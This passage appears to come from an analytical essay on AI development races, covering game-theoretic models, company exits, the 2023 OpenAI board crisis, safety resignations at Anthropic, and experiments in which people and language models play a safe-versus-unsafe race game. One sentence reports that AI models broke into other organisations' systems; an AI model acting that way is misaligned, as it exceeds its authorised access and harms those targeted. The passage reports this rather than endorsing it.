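In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he asks why the United States would still be in control of it. The last question is the most damaging for anyone who fears loss of control, because winning the race against China protects a country from Chinese AI but not from an American system that its developers can't control.

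### Racing to the top

In the argument so far, the newcomer can help only by winning. Amodei's race to the top adds a second way, making its rivals safer. In the notation above, he is claiming that $\Delta$ can be negative. His first example is recruits who tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. He says this works "almost without fail" once a few have done it, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar influence.

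Amodei's other main example is the responsible scaling policy, a commitment to adopt stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, and he says the other companies followed within months. Anthropic has since loosened its pledge to pause. Amodei also told ChinaTalk that a voluntary example works partly through the threat of regulation, because one responsible company makes the others look bad to lawmakers.

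Amodei says that racing to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he admits that leading speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sets off two races at once, because its rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so he thinks the world gets too little safety in return for a faster race. He also points to Amodei's remark that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, a company could stay slightly behind the frontier and keep much of its influence while adding less to the speed of the race.

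Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but sees a flaw in it. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, so they may praise a safety practice they don't care much about. The companies they turn down would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. This mistake would still make those companies safer for a while, but the effect might fade once they noticed the mistake.

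The evidence for the race to the top is mostly Amodei's own account, and it concerns practices that rivals can adopt without taking much time away from building models, such as publishing a policy. The practices that Dafoe counts as safety do slow a company down, and recruits would have to value them very highly for rivals to copy them. Anthropic's own plans also depend heavily on speed. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

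### Why the most optimistic people decide

Advanced AI may get built even if every potential founder is sincere and unselfish and most of them conclude that building it is a bad idea, because only one of them has to disagree. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise whenever several people can each do something that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgment of whether it would do good.

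In their model, a project has a true value $V^*$, and each of $N$ people estimates it with a random error. Each goes ahead if their estimate is above zero. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person goes ahead is

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N.$$

Suppose the true value is −1, so the project is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person working alone has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is 58 percent with five people and 82 percent with ten. The group errs because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, not because anyone in the model is greedy or biased.

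The people who go ahead also overestimate the project's value on average. With these numbers, they put it at about +0.5, when it is really −1. This is a selection effect on beliefs. An outsider who looked only at the people building the technology would find them thoughtful, well-meaning and convinced that it was worth the risk, because everyone who disagreed had stayed out.

Bostrom and colleagues note a related problem with putting such decisions to a vote among those able to act. The vote would exclude people who lack the means to act only because they decided long ago that the project was a bad idea. For example, a vote among frontier developers on whether to build advanced AI would leave out nearly everyone who had refused to become a developer.

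Motives such as money and scientific ambition make the curse worse if they bias people's judgment. If every estimate in the example is too high by 0.5, the chance that at least one of five people goes ahead rises from 58 to 84 percent. Shared errors make the curse weaker. Many founders of AI companies have worked together and read the same arguments, so the opinions of five founders aren't fully independent. Without the upward bias, if all five made exactly the same error, the chance would be 16 percent again.

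Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position be more reluctant to act alone. They can accept the result of a vote, or require a higher estimated value before going ahead. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally likely, two people should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four people should each require at least 1. One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that even if dissent has done good overall, this may be because other pressures towards conformity were too strong.

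The curse fits the first decision to build advanced AI better than it fits later ones. In the model, a project has the same value whoever carries it out, but the "better us" argument is that the value depends on who does. When Amodei and Sutskever founded their companies, others were already building AI, so each founder was asking whether one more developer would help. Founders can still be wrong about that, and those who most overrate their own company are the most likely to start one.

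### The suicide region

The unilateralist's curse needs people to make mistakes. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, describes a race in which two players deploy a dangerous AI even though both judge the risk correctly and expect to lose by it. The AI is worth $V$ and costs $I$ to deploy. It is safe with probability $\pi$, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player $D$. If it is safe, the player who didn't deploy gets a share $S$ of its value. The payoffs for the leader, who deploys first, and for the follower are

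$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

The catastrophe costs both players the same, so the term $(1-\pi)D$ disappears when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead whenever $V$ is above

$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

Deploying is only worth more than nothing, however, when $V$ is above

$$V_S = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. Suppose the winner takes everything ($S = 0$), the AI is 80 percent likely to be safe, deployment costs 10 and each player would lose 200 in a catastrophe. Then $V_P$ is 12.5 and $V_S$ is 62.5. If the AI is worth 40, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each player would rather lead, even at a loss. If each player would instead lose 300 in a catastrophe, $V_S$ rises to 87.5 and $V_P$ stays at 12.5. A worse catastrophe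 therefore widens the suicide region without reducing either player's incentive to lead.

Tan then lets each player believe that its own AI is safer than its rival's. With $S = 0$, the advantage of leading becomes

$$L - F = \pi_{self}V - I + D(\pi_{self} - \pi_{rival}).$$

The last term is the value a player places on keeping a less careful rival from going first. Suppose a player thinks its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. If a catastrophe would do 200 units of harm, the last term is worth 20, twice the cost of deployment. The player would want to deploy first even if the AI had no value. The more it fears a catastrophe, the larger this term becomes. Tan calls this the Saviour's Trap, because two players can each believe the other is less careful, and both then deploy before doing the safety research that would have made either system safer. He gives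 Altman, Amodei and Musk as examples of people who reason this way. Amodei rejects that description in his account of the race to the top, but his argument about China comes close to it.

The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. In the example, a player who deploys expects to lose 18, but both players get zero if neither deploys. A player who was sure that its rival would wait would therefore wait too. The same is true in the Saviour's Trap when the AI is worthless, since a player then loses 50 by going first and 60 by going second, but nothing if neither deploys. Tan defends the assumption by saying that he models a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default. His result therefore also depends mainly on the first premise of "better us".

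In Tan's basic model, convincing a rival of the danger can't change what it does, but it can in models that don't fix the rival's behaviour in advance. Tan cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who study the choice before a race begins and find that cooperation can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which a leader may pause while its rival sprints to catch up. The rival stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful.

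Tan also assumes two players who don't mind risk, who would suffer equally from a catastrophe and whose AI becomes safer the longer they wait. He expects the main result to hold with more players, because the harm from a catastrophe would still cancel out. The result depends heavily on the winner taking nearly everything. As the follower's share approaches one half, the value at which going first becomes attractive rises without limit, and with equal shares neither player has a reason to hurry.

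## Who leaves the race, and who is pushed out?

A developer can join a race for good reasons and still be unable to stay in it. Economists have studied this problem most closely in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery gets the patent and the others get nothing. In their models, a firm may give up while it still has a real chance of winning. Its decision depends on how far behind it is and how much it wants the prize, and a developer that fears a catastrophe may want it less.

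### Why a laggard gives up

In his doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) uses a running race to explain why a competitor who is behind may drop out. In his example, running hurts, and it hurts more at higher speeds. A runner who starts well behind may give up because the leader could outdo any sprint the follower might reasonably attempt. The leader can then win without running very fast.

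A tiny head start is sometimes enough to keep a rival out of a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes two firms working on the same invention. The longer a firm has worked on it, the more likely it is to make the discovery in the next month. One firm alone would expect a profit, but two firms that carried on to the end would each expect a loss. The firm that started earlier will be the first to reach the point where it would expect a profit from carrying on even against a rival. The later firm would still expect a loss at that point, so it would leave. Because it can foresee this, it never starts, even though discovery is partly luck and it might have won.

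This result holds only if the follower can never overtake the leader in accumulated knowledge. Fudenberg and colleagues call this leapfrogging and show that it keeps followers in the race. If the research has two stages, a lucky follower may finish the first stage before the leader, and the former leader may then drop out.

A follower can also leapfrog the leader if the leader can't see what it is doing. In another of their examples, each firm can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than twice the cost, and learns only afterwards what its rival did. If a firm is two or more steps behind, it gives up at once and the leader slows to one step per period. A firm that is one step behind sometimes takes two steps in a period.

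Suppose the prize is worth 100, and a firm can take one step at a cost of 8 or sprint two steps at a cost of 20. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader always took the single step, the follower would sprint and draw level, and each would have an even chance of the prize. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would give up and the leader would not need to sprint. In equilibrium the leader sprints 60 percent of the time and the follower 24 percent, which gives the follower about a 5 percent chance of winning. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the follower gives up at smaller gaps when each firm sees the other's progress sooner, so secrecy keeps laggards in the race.

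Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, find that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects at most the first stage of its race. The firm that starts closest to the finish does not always win, because patience, efficiency and the value each firm places on the prize also matter. Vickers points out that a firm that wants the prize much more than its rival can drive that rival out even when it is behind.

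When luck affects progress in a race, a competitor that falls behind reduces its effort by degrees rather than quitting outright. In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987) finds the same pattern in a race with two stages.

The leading AI developers are close together, keep their best systems private and have overtaken one another more than once. Under those conditions, models of AI races predict few exits among the leaders and more among firms that are well behind. In these models, an exit can reduce the danger even if the firm that leaves is careful, because the leader can then slow down with less risk of being overtaken.

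### When caution keeps a developer out

A standard model of a contest shows how the value of the prize affects who takes part. Each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort. If developer $i$ values the prize at $V_i$ and makes an effort costing $x_i$, and total effort is $X$, its expected payoff is

$$V_i\,\frac{x_i}{X} - x_i.$$

A developer gains from one more unit of effort as long as $V_i(X - x_i)/X^2$ is greater than 1. For a developer that has made no effort yet, this condition reduces to $V_i > X$. Such a developer should enter only if the prize is worth more to it than its rivals' total effort so far.

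Suppose two rivals value the prize at 100 each. In equilibrium each spends 25, for a total of 50. A third developer also values safe AI at 100, but it sees a 20 percent chance that its own AI would cause a catastrophe, which it counts as a loss of 200. It therefore values winning at $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 200 = 40$. Its first unit of effort would give it about a 2 percent chance of winning, which is worth 0.8, less than the effort itself, so it stays out. If it counted a catastrophe as a loss of 100, it would value winning at 60 and would enter. It would then spend about 5 and win 9 percent of the time.

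In the first case, only developers that ignore the danger are in the race, although no developer has become less careful. This is Dafoe's selection effect without any incentive effect. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, similarly find that competitors that value the prize less tend not to take part in contests for political favours.

The third developer's entry doesn't change much. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006) proves that an extra player in this kind of contest increases total spending and lowers everyone else's chance of winning. Here total spending rises from 50 to about 54.5. The previous section's invented risks were 30 percent if a rival wins and 20 percent if the careful newcomer does. With those risks, a newcomer that wins 9 percent of the time lowers the overall risk by less than one percentage point.

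An outsider who saw only that the third developer had stayed out couldn't tell why. *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants* (Stein, 2002) models competitors who differ in both ability and how much they want to win. Like the developer that values the prize at 40, one that values it at 100 but must spend two and a half times as much as its rivals for the same effort stays out, though it may be no more careful than them.

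The example also assumes that the careful developer suffers from a catastrophe only if its own AI causes it. That is reasonable for lawsuits, a ruined reputation or a bad conscience, but wrong for a disaster that would harm everyone. In that case, as in Tan's model, the decision to enter depends on how much better winning is than losing. If the developer thinks every competitor's AI, including its own, is 20 percent likely to cause a catastrophe worth −200 to it, winning is still worth 40, but losing is now worth −40. The difference is 80, so it enters. The table adds a case in which the developer thinks its rivals' AI is more dangerous than its own.

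| What the third developer expects | Gain from winning rather than losing | Total effort | Its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of 200, only from its own AI (20% risk) | 40 | 50 | Stays out |
| A loss of 100, only from its own AI (20% risk) | 60 | 54.5 | 9% |
| A loss of 200 from anyone's AI (20% risk for all) | 80 | 61.5 | 23% |
| A loss of 200 from anyone's AI (20% risk for its own, 30% for rivals') | 100 | 66.7 | 33% |

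In the last row, as in Tan's Saviour's Trap, distrust of its rivals makes the developer compete as hard as those that ignore the danger completely. Vickers studies an extreme version, in which one firm wants only to stop its rival from winning, and finds that this aim gives the firm a strategic advantage. So this kind of contest pushes out people who think they can avoid the harm by not taking part, or who trust their rivals. It keeps those who fear AI and distrust everyone else who is building it, as several of the founders in the previous section do.

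Money also matters less in the model than it does in frontier AI. In the model, a developer that spends a fifth as much as its only rival still wins one time in six, but a real company that can afford only a fifth of a competitive training run may have almost no chance.

### Companies that stopped training frontier models

An AI company can give up even after raising a lot of money, although lack of money is the usual explanation. Inflection, which Mustafa Suleyman co-founded after leaving DeepMind, raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 it released a model that it said came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses, and its new chief executive said it would no longer compete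 to build the largest models.

Adept, which was building AI to operate office software, made a similar deal with Amazon that June. It said that continuing to train its own models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money. In August Google hired the founders of Character.AI, which makes chatbots with personalities, in a deal that included a licence to the startup's technology and reportedly cost Google $2.7 billion. Character.AI's interim chief executive later said that training frontier models had become too expensive for the company.

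Developers outside the United States have also pulled back for financial reasons. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, moved away from building its own large models in 2024 because its founder thought a European model wasn't enough to support a business. In China, 01.AI stopped training the largest models around the start of 2025, and its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said only big technology companies could afford to continue.

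These are the companies' own explanations, and "too expensive" is easier to admit than a weak product or poor management. Talent also played a part, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google were paying in large part for key researchers. The number of competitors fell, but most of those researchers stayed in the race and took their ideas to richer companies. Noam Shazeer of Character.AI became one of the technical leaders of Google's Gemini, and Suleyman went on to build models at Microsoft.

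None of these companies said it was leaving because advanced AI was too dangerous, and no frontier developer appears to have left for that reason. The companies that left also show little sign of having been unusually careful. Suleyman is a partial exception, because he had published a book on the need to contain AI a few months before he left Inflection, but caution didn't end Inflection's attempt to compete. A list like this leaves out developers that were too worried to start.

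### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI came close to collapse in November 2023, when four of its six directors (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) removed Altman as chief executive. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. When executives warned that the company might fall apart, Toner reportedly replied that its collapse could be consistent with its mission. The directors also reportedly asked Amodei to take over and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, which would have removed a competitor from the race, but he declined.

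Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and only D'Angelo stayed on.

There is less evidence than the usual summary suggests that directors who cared about safety tried to slow OpenAI down and lost. The board said publicly that it removed Altman because he hadn't been consistently candid with it. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. But some of the examples Toner later gave of his lack of candour did concern safety. She said he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

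Nearly all of OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft and continued the same work there. Whatever the directors' reasons were, a board that wanted to stop a frontier project would face the same problem. The employees' motives were mixed too, since many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. In 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote that a company's self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and called for regulation.

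### Researchers who resign

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than humans, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team. Leike joined Anthropic to work on safety at a company he trusted more, which was also why Amodei's group had founded it.

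Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, also left that spring. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI stopped enforcing them and let former staff keep their shares. His resignation clearly changed a company policy, but that policy concerned departing staff and did not affect how fast OpenAI builds AI.

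Two resignations from Anthropic in 2026 cast more doubt on the idea that worried staff can simply move to a safer company. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his Wall Street Journal interview, reports that he had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, and he resigned on 8 September.

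Coxon contrasts his two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in the thread announcing his decision, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints at length in Turkish. He writes that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in the danger. People at Anthropic understand it well, he writes, but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. This is the "better us" argument from the previous section, described by someone who had worked among people who accept it.

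Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Scientists on the atomic bomb project faced a similar choice, and Joseph Rotblat left while Robert Oppenheimer stayed. Benton chose to join METR, where he hopes to help outsiders see what AI companies are doing.

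### Do they leave a less careful staff behind?

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and 20 of them would refuse to release a model that had failed a safety test. Five of the 20 resign. If the company replaces them with people who have the same mix of views as the original staff, one of the five newcomers will be as careful as those who left. The company now has 16 such researchers, although nobody has changed their mind. If news of the resignations puts careful applicants off, it may have only 15.

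The effect of a departure also depends on the person's job. When a safety researcher like Benton leaves, the company has one fewer person working to reduce the risk, while losing a pretraining researcher like Coxon may slow its work on more capable models a little until it finds a replacement. Coxon accepts that his resignation alone won't slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

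There is little data on who stays. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated in August 2024 that about half of the roughly thirty people there who had worked on the long-term dangers of AI had left. That is a high rate, but it is one person's estimate and doesn't show who replaced those who left. News reports such as Rai's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026) list prominent people who left over safety but don't report how many equally worried colleagues stayed.

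SignalFire, a venture capital firm, published broader estimates in 2025. It put two-year staff retention at 80 percent for Anthropic, 78 percent for Google DeepMind and 67 percent for OpenAI, and found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as from Anthropic to OpenAI. If careful people are moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI's staff could become less careful while the industry's staff as a whole stays the same. But the figures cover people in all kinds of jobs, and Anthropic was growing fast, which would attract people who don't care about safety.

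Leaving can be expensive, so resignations probably understate how many people are worried. Kim notes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon left before his stock options vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and added that Anthropic has no plan yet. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10 percent and means it.

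Anthropic seems to tolerate open disagreement, since a senior employee can say this and keep his job, but that doesn't show that the disagreement changes what the company builds. Staff who stay have the most influence when they act together, because a company can replace one researcher much more easily than a whole team. The OpenAI employees who brought Altman back as chief executive showed how strong that influence can be, although they didn't use it to slow anything down. Coxon ended his thread by urging researchers at AI companies to use the moment to demand different terms.

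After Coxon left Anthropic, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to WSVN's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon had suggested that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

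Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the industry to slow down when safeguards can't keep up, and proposed giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Business Standard describes Coxon's resignation as the latest trigger for this change of mood. The timing fits that account, and the proposal for evaluators is close to what Benton had asked for the day before. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems earlier in the year, and OpenAI had already slowed some of its work in August. METR had also begun its assessment of Anthropic before either man resigned.

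## Does time pressure favour reckless developers?

Amodei's call for a slowdown rests on the idea that haste crowds out safety work. Haste could also give the least careful developers an advantage. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this possibility by having developers copy whichever strategy earns the most. In the model, carelessness often spreads when the prize can be won soon, and careful strategies do much better when it takes a long time to win.

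### When the prize is near

In the model, two developers race to complete $W$ steps. Safe development completes one step per round and costs $c$ each round. Unsafe development avoids that cost and is $s$ times as fast. Each round, the developers also share an income $b$ from the products they already sell, and the faster one gets more. Whoever finishes first wins a prize $B$, and they split it if they finish together.

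An unsafe developer has a probability $p_r$ of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In each round there is also a probability $p_{fo}$ that someone discovers it is unsafe, and it then earns nothing for that round.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, which means they start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Developers with low earnings tend to copy the strategies of those with high earnings, and occasionally one tries another strategy at random. No developer leaves the race, so an unsafe strategy spreads because developers change their behaviour. The same equations could describe a selection effect, in which careful companies fail and reckless ones replace them.

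In the main example, the prize is worth 10,000, the shared income from existing products is 4 per round, safety costs 1 per round and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. If the race takes 100 steps, a developer that wins at the safe speed earns 100 per round from the prize. The table shows average earnings per round, after allowing for setbacks. It leaves out the income from existing products, which is small by comparison.

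| Setback risk | Two safe developers | Two unsafe developers | An unsafe developer facing a safe one | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 | Unsafe development |
| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 | Unsafe development |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 | Safe development |

At a setback risk of 60 percent, the developers are in the same position as the two couriers. Each earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, because it gets 60 instead of 50 against a safe rival and 30 instead of almost nothing against an unsafe one. But if both are unsafe, they get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each by both being safe.

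Two unsafe developers earn less than two safe ones whenever $p_r$ is above $1 - 1/s$, but safe development spreads only when $p_r$ is above a higher threshold, $1 - 1/(3s)$. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast ($s = 1.5$), the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. If it triples the developer's speed ($s = 3$), they are 67 and 89 percent.

At a setback risk of 70 percent, a single unsafe developer among safe ones would earn 45, less than the 50 a safe developer earns. Unsafe development still tends to take over in the long run, because a safe developer loses the whole prize whenever it competes with an unsafe one.

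Detection makes little difference in a short race because an unsafe developer who is caught loses only one round's income, which is tiny compared with the prize. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, unsafe development dominates at a setback risk of 60 percent, even though the chance of detection in each round is 50 percent.

Adding more developers makes a short race worse. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then takes the prize from all the safe ones. As their number grows, the range of risks at which safe development spreads by itself shrinks and eventually disappears.

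### When the prize is distant

If the same race takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so nearly all the earnings come from existing products. With a setback risk of 60 percent and a 10 percent chance of detection, a developer facing a safe rival earns 1 per round if it is safe and 0.86 if it is unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 0.84 if safe and 0.79 if unsafe. Safe developers earn more in both cases, because one that falls behind loses only a little income and not the whole prize.

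Detection now matters much more, since it takes away the income that the developers are competing for. Suppose the chance of detection is one half and the setback risk is only 20 percent. Each developer earns more by being safe, whatever its rival does, so both are safe and each earns 1 per round. They would each earn 1.2 if both were unsafe, mainly because they would save the cost of safety. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should monitor less in such a case.

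In the short race, they recommend regulation only when the setback risk is between the two thresholds, which are 33 and 78 percent in the example. Developers choose safety without regulation when the risk is higher, and regulation would lower their earnings when it is lower.

This conclusion depends on whose welfare counts, and Han and colleagues count only what the developers earn. In a version where all the racers share the damage from a setback, the thresholds for a short race stay the same. But a catastrophe caused by AI could also harm people outside the race, who get none of the prize. A regulator who cared about those people might reasonably act at a setback risk of 20 percent or even 2 percent.

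The contrast between near and distant prizes is more useful than the exact thresholds. A developer that expects recursive self-improvement within two years is in a short race, while one that expects decades of competition over ordinary software is in a long one. The same company could therefore become less careful just because it came to believe the race would end soon.

### People playing the race

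In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a similar game online. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant.

In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They earned 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

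Only players who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback, and those who did lost all their points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Each pair played with one of these maximums.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would act more safely with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60. But participants made unsafe choices in 56 percent of decisions at both levels. Their general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour.

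The rules may explain why the maximum setback risk mattered so little. Two players who always choose safe for nine rounds can expect 59 points each. If one of them chooses unsafe just once, that player's setback risk is only 10 percent, even when the maximum is 90 percent. The player also wins the whole prize, so the expected payoff rises to about 99 points.

With a maximum of 10 percent, people chose unsafe 64 percent of the time. This differed from each of the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate difference. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how the first participants behaved. South Africans made up 69 percent of it, compared with 23 percent of the group with a maximum of 60 percent. The difference is no longer statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

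The other player's previous choice was a much better predictor. After the other player chose unsafe, the odds that a player would choose unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high. That would turn a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe into a 70 percent chance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, though, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to do so again. These results are hard to interpret partly because choosing unsafe puts a player ahead, so the leaders include many people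 who were inclined to take risks from the start.

Both findings came from exploratory analysis after the original predictions had failed, and they show associations rather than causes. Every participant also had a rival and the same incentive to win. Without a group that played alone or for a smaller prize, the experiment can't show that competition made people less careful.

The rules of this game reward recklessness directly. Both players always play the same number of rounds, so the one who makes more unsafe choices is always ahead at the end. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, the most capable team wins however much everyone cuts safety. A real race probably falls between the two, since precautions take time but so does fixing a careless mistake.

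A participant with £2 at stake is also in a very different position from the head of an AI company. Participants saw exactly how far their rival had got and how much risk it had taken, and they couldn't talk to the rival or hurt anyone else. A player who lost kept a few points and faced no setback, so someone who was behind had little to lose by gambling. Every race ended by the same rule, so the experiment didn't test Han and colleagues' claim about near and distant prizes.

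### Language models playing the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports a repeat of the game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so this is not an independent check of their earlier work. The team ran 60 players for each model and compared their first five rounds with those of the 340 people.

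People chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The figure was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5 and 54 for GPT-5.4-nano, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but it responded to the race differently.

People also differed from one another far more than most of the models' players did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found people in all eleven. The Claude Opus 5 players all fell into two of those patterns, and in both, each side played safe in the first round.

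The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, and the same was true of Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum setback risk. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model predicts a similar pattern when players reliably copy success, with 99 percent unsafe choices at the lowest risk and 2 percent at the highest. People's choices changed much less sharply with risk.

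A model's rate of unsafe choices depends heavily on the personality its user asks it to adopt. Among the models given a full range of personalities, changing the instructions from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no relationship with how they played.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano with no assigned personality chose the unsafe option 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When its instructions made it keen on risk, it chose that option more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because players who take more risks become leaders, which would also explain the puzzle in the human data.

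It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that was not one of the seven. It correctly recalled the rules 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its choices depended partly on which letter meant safe. The seven models may have understood the game better, but some of their caution could still be a reaction to the word "unsafe".

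These results are even weaker evidence about companies than the human results. Each model responded to a description of a game, with no money, staff or customers at stake. The results would become more relevant if companies let models decide how much testing to do.

### When does a laggard gamble?

The experiments leave it unclear whether being behind makes a competitor reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft from 2022, gives a reason to expect the answer to differ between races. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At any time, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state that has fully mastered the technology can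 deploy it without risk.

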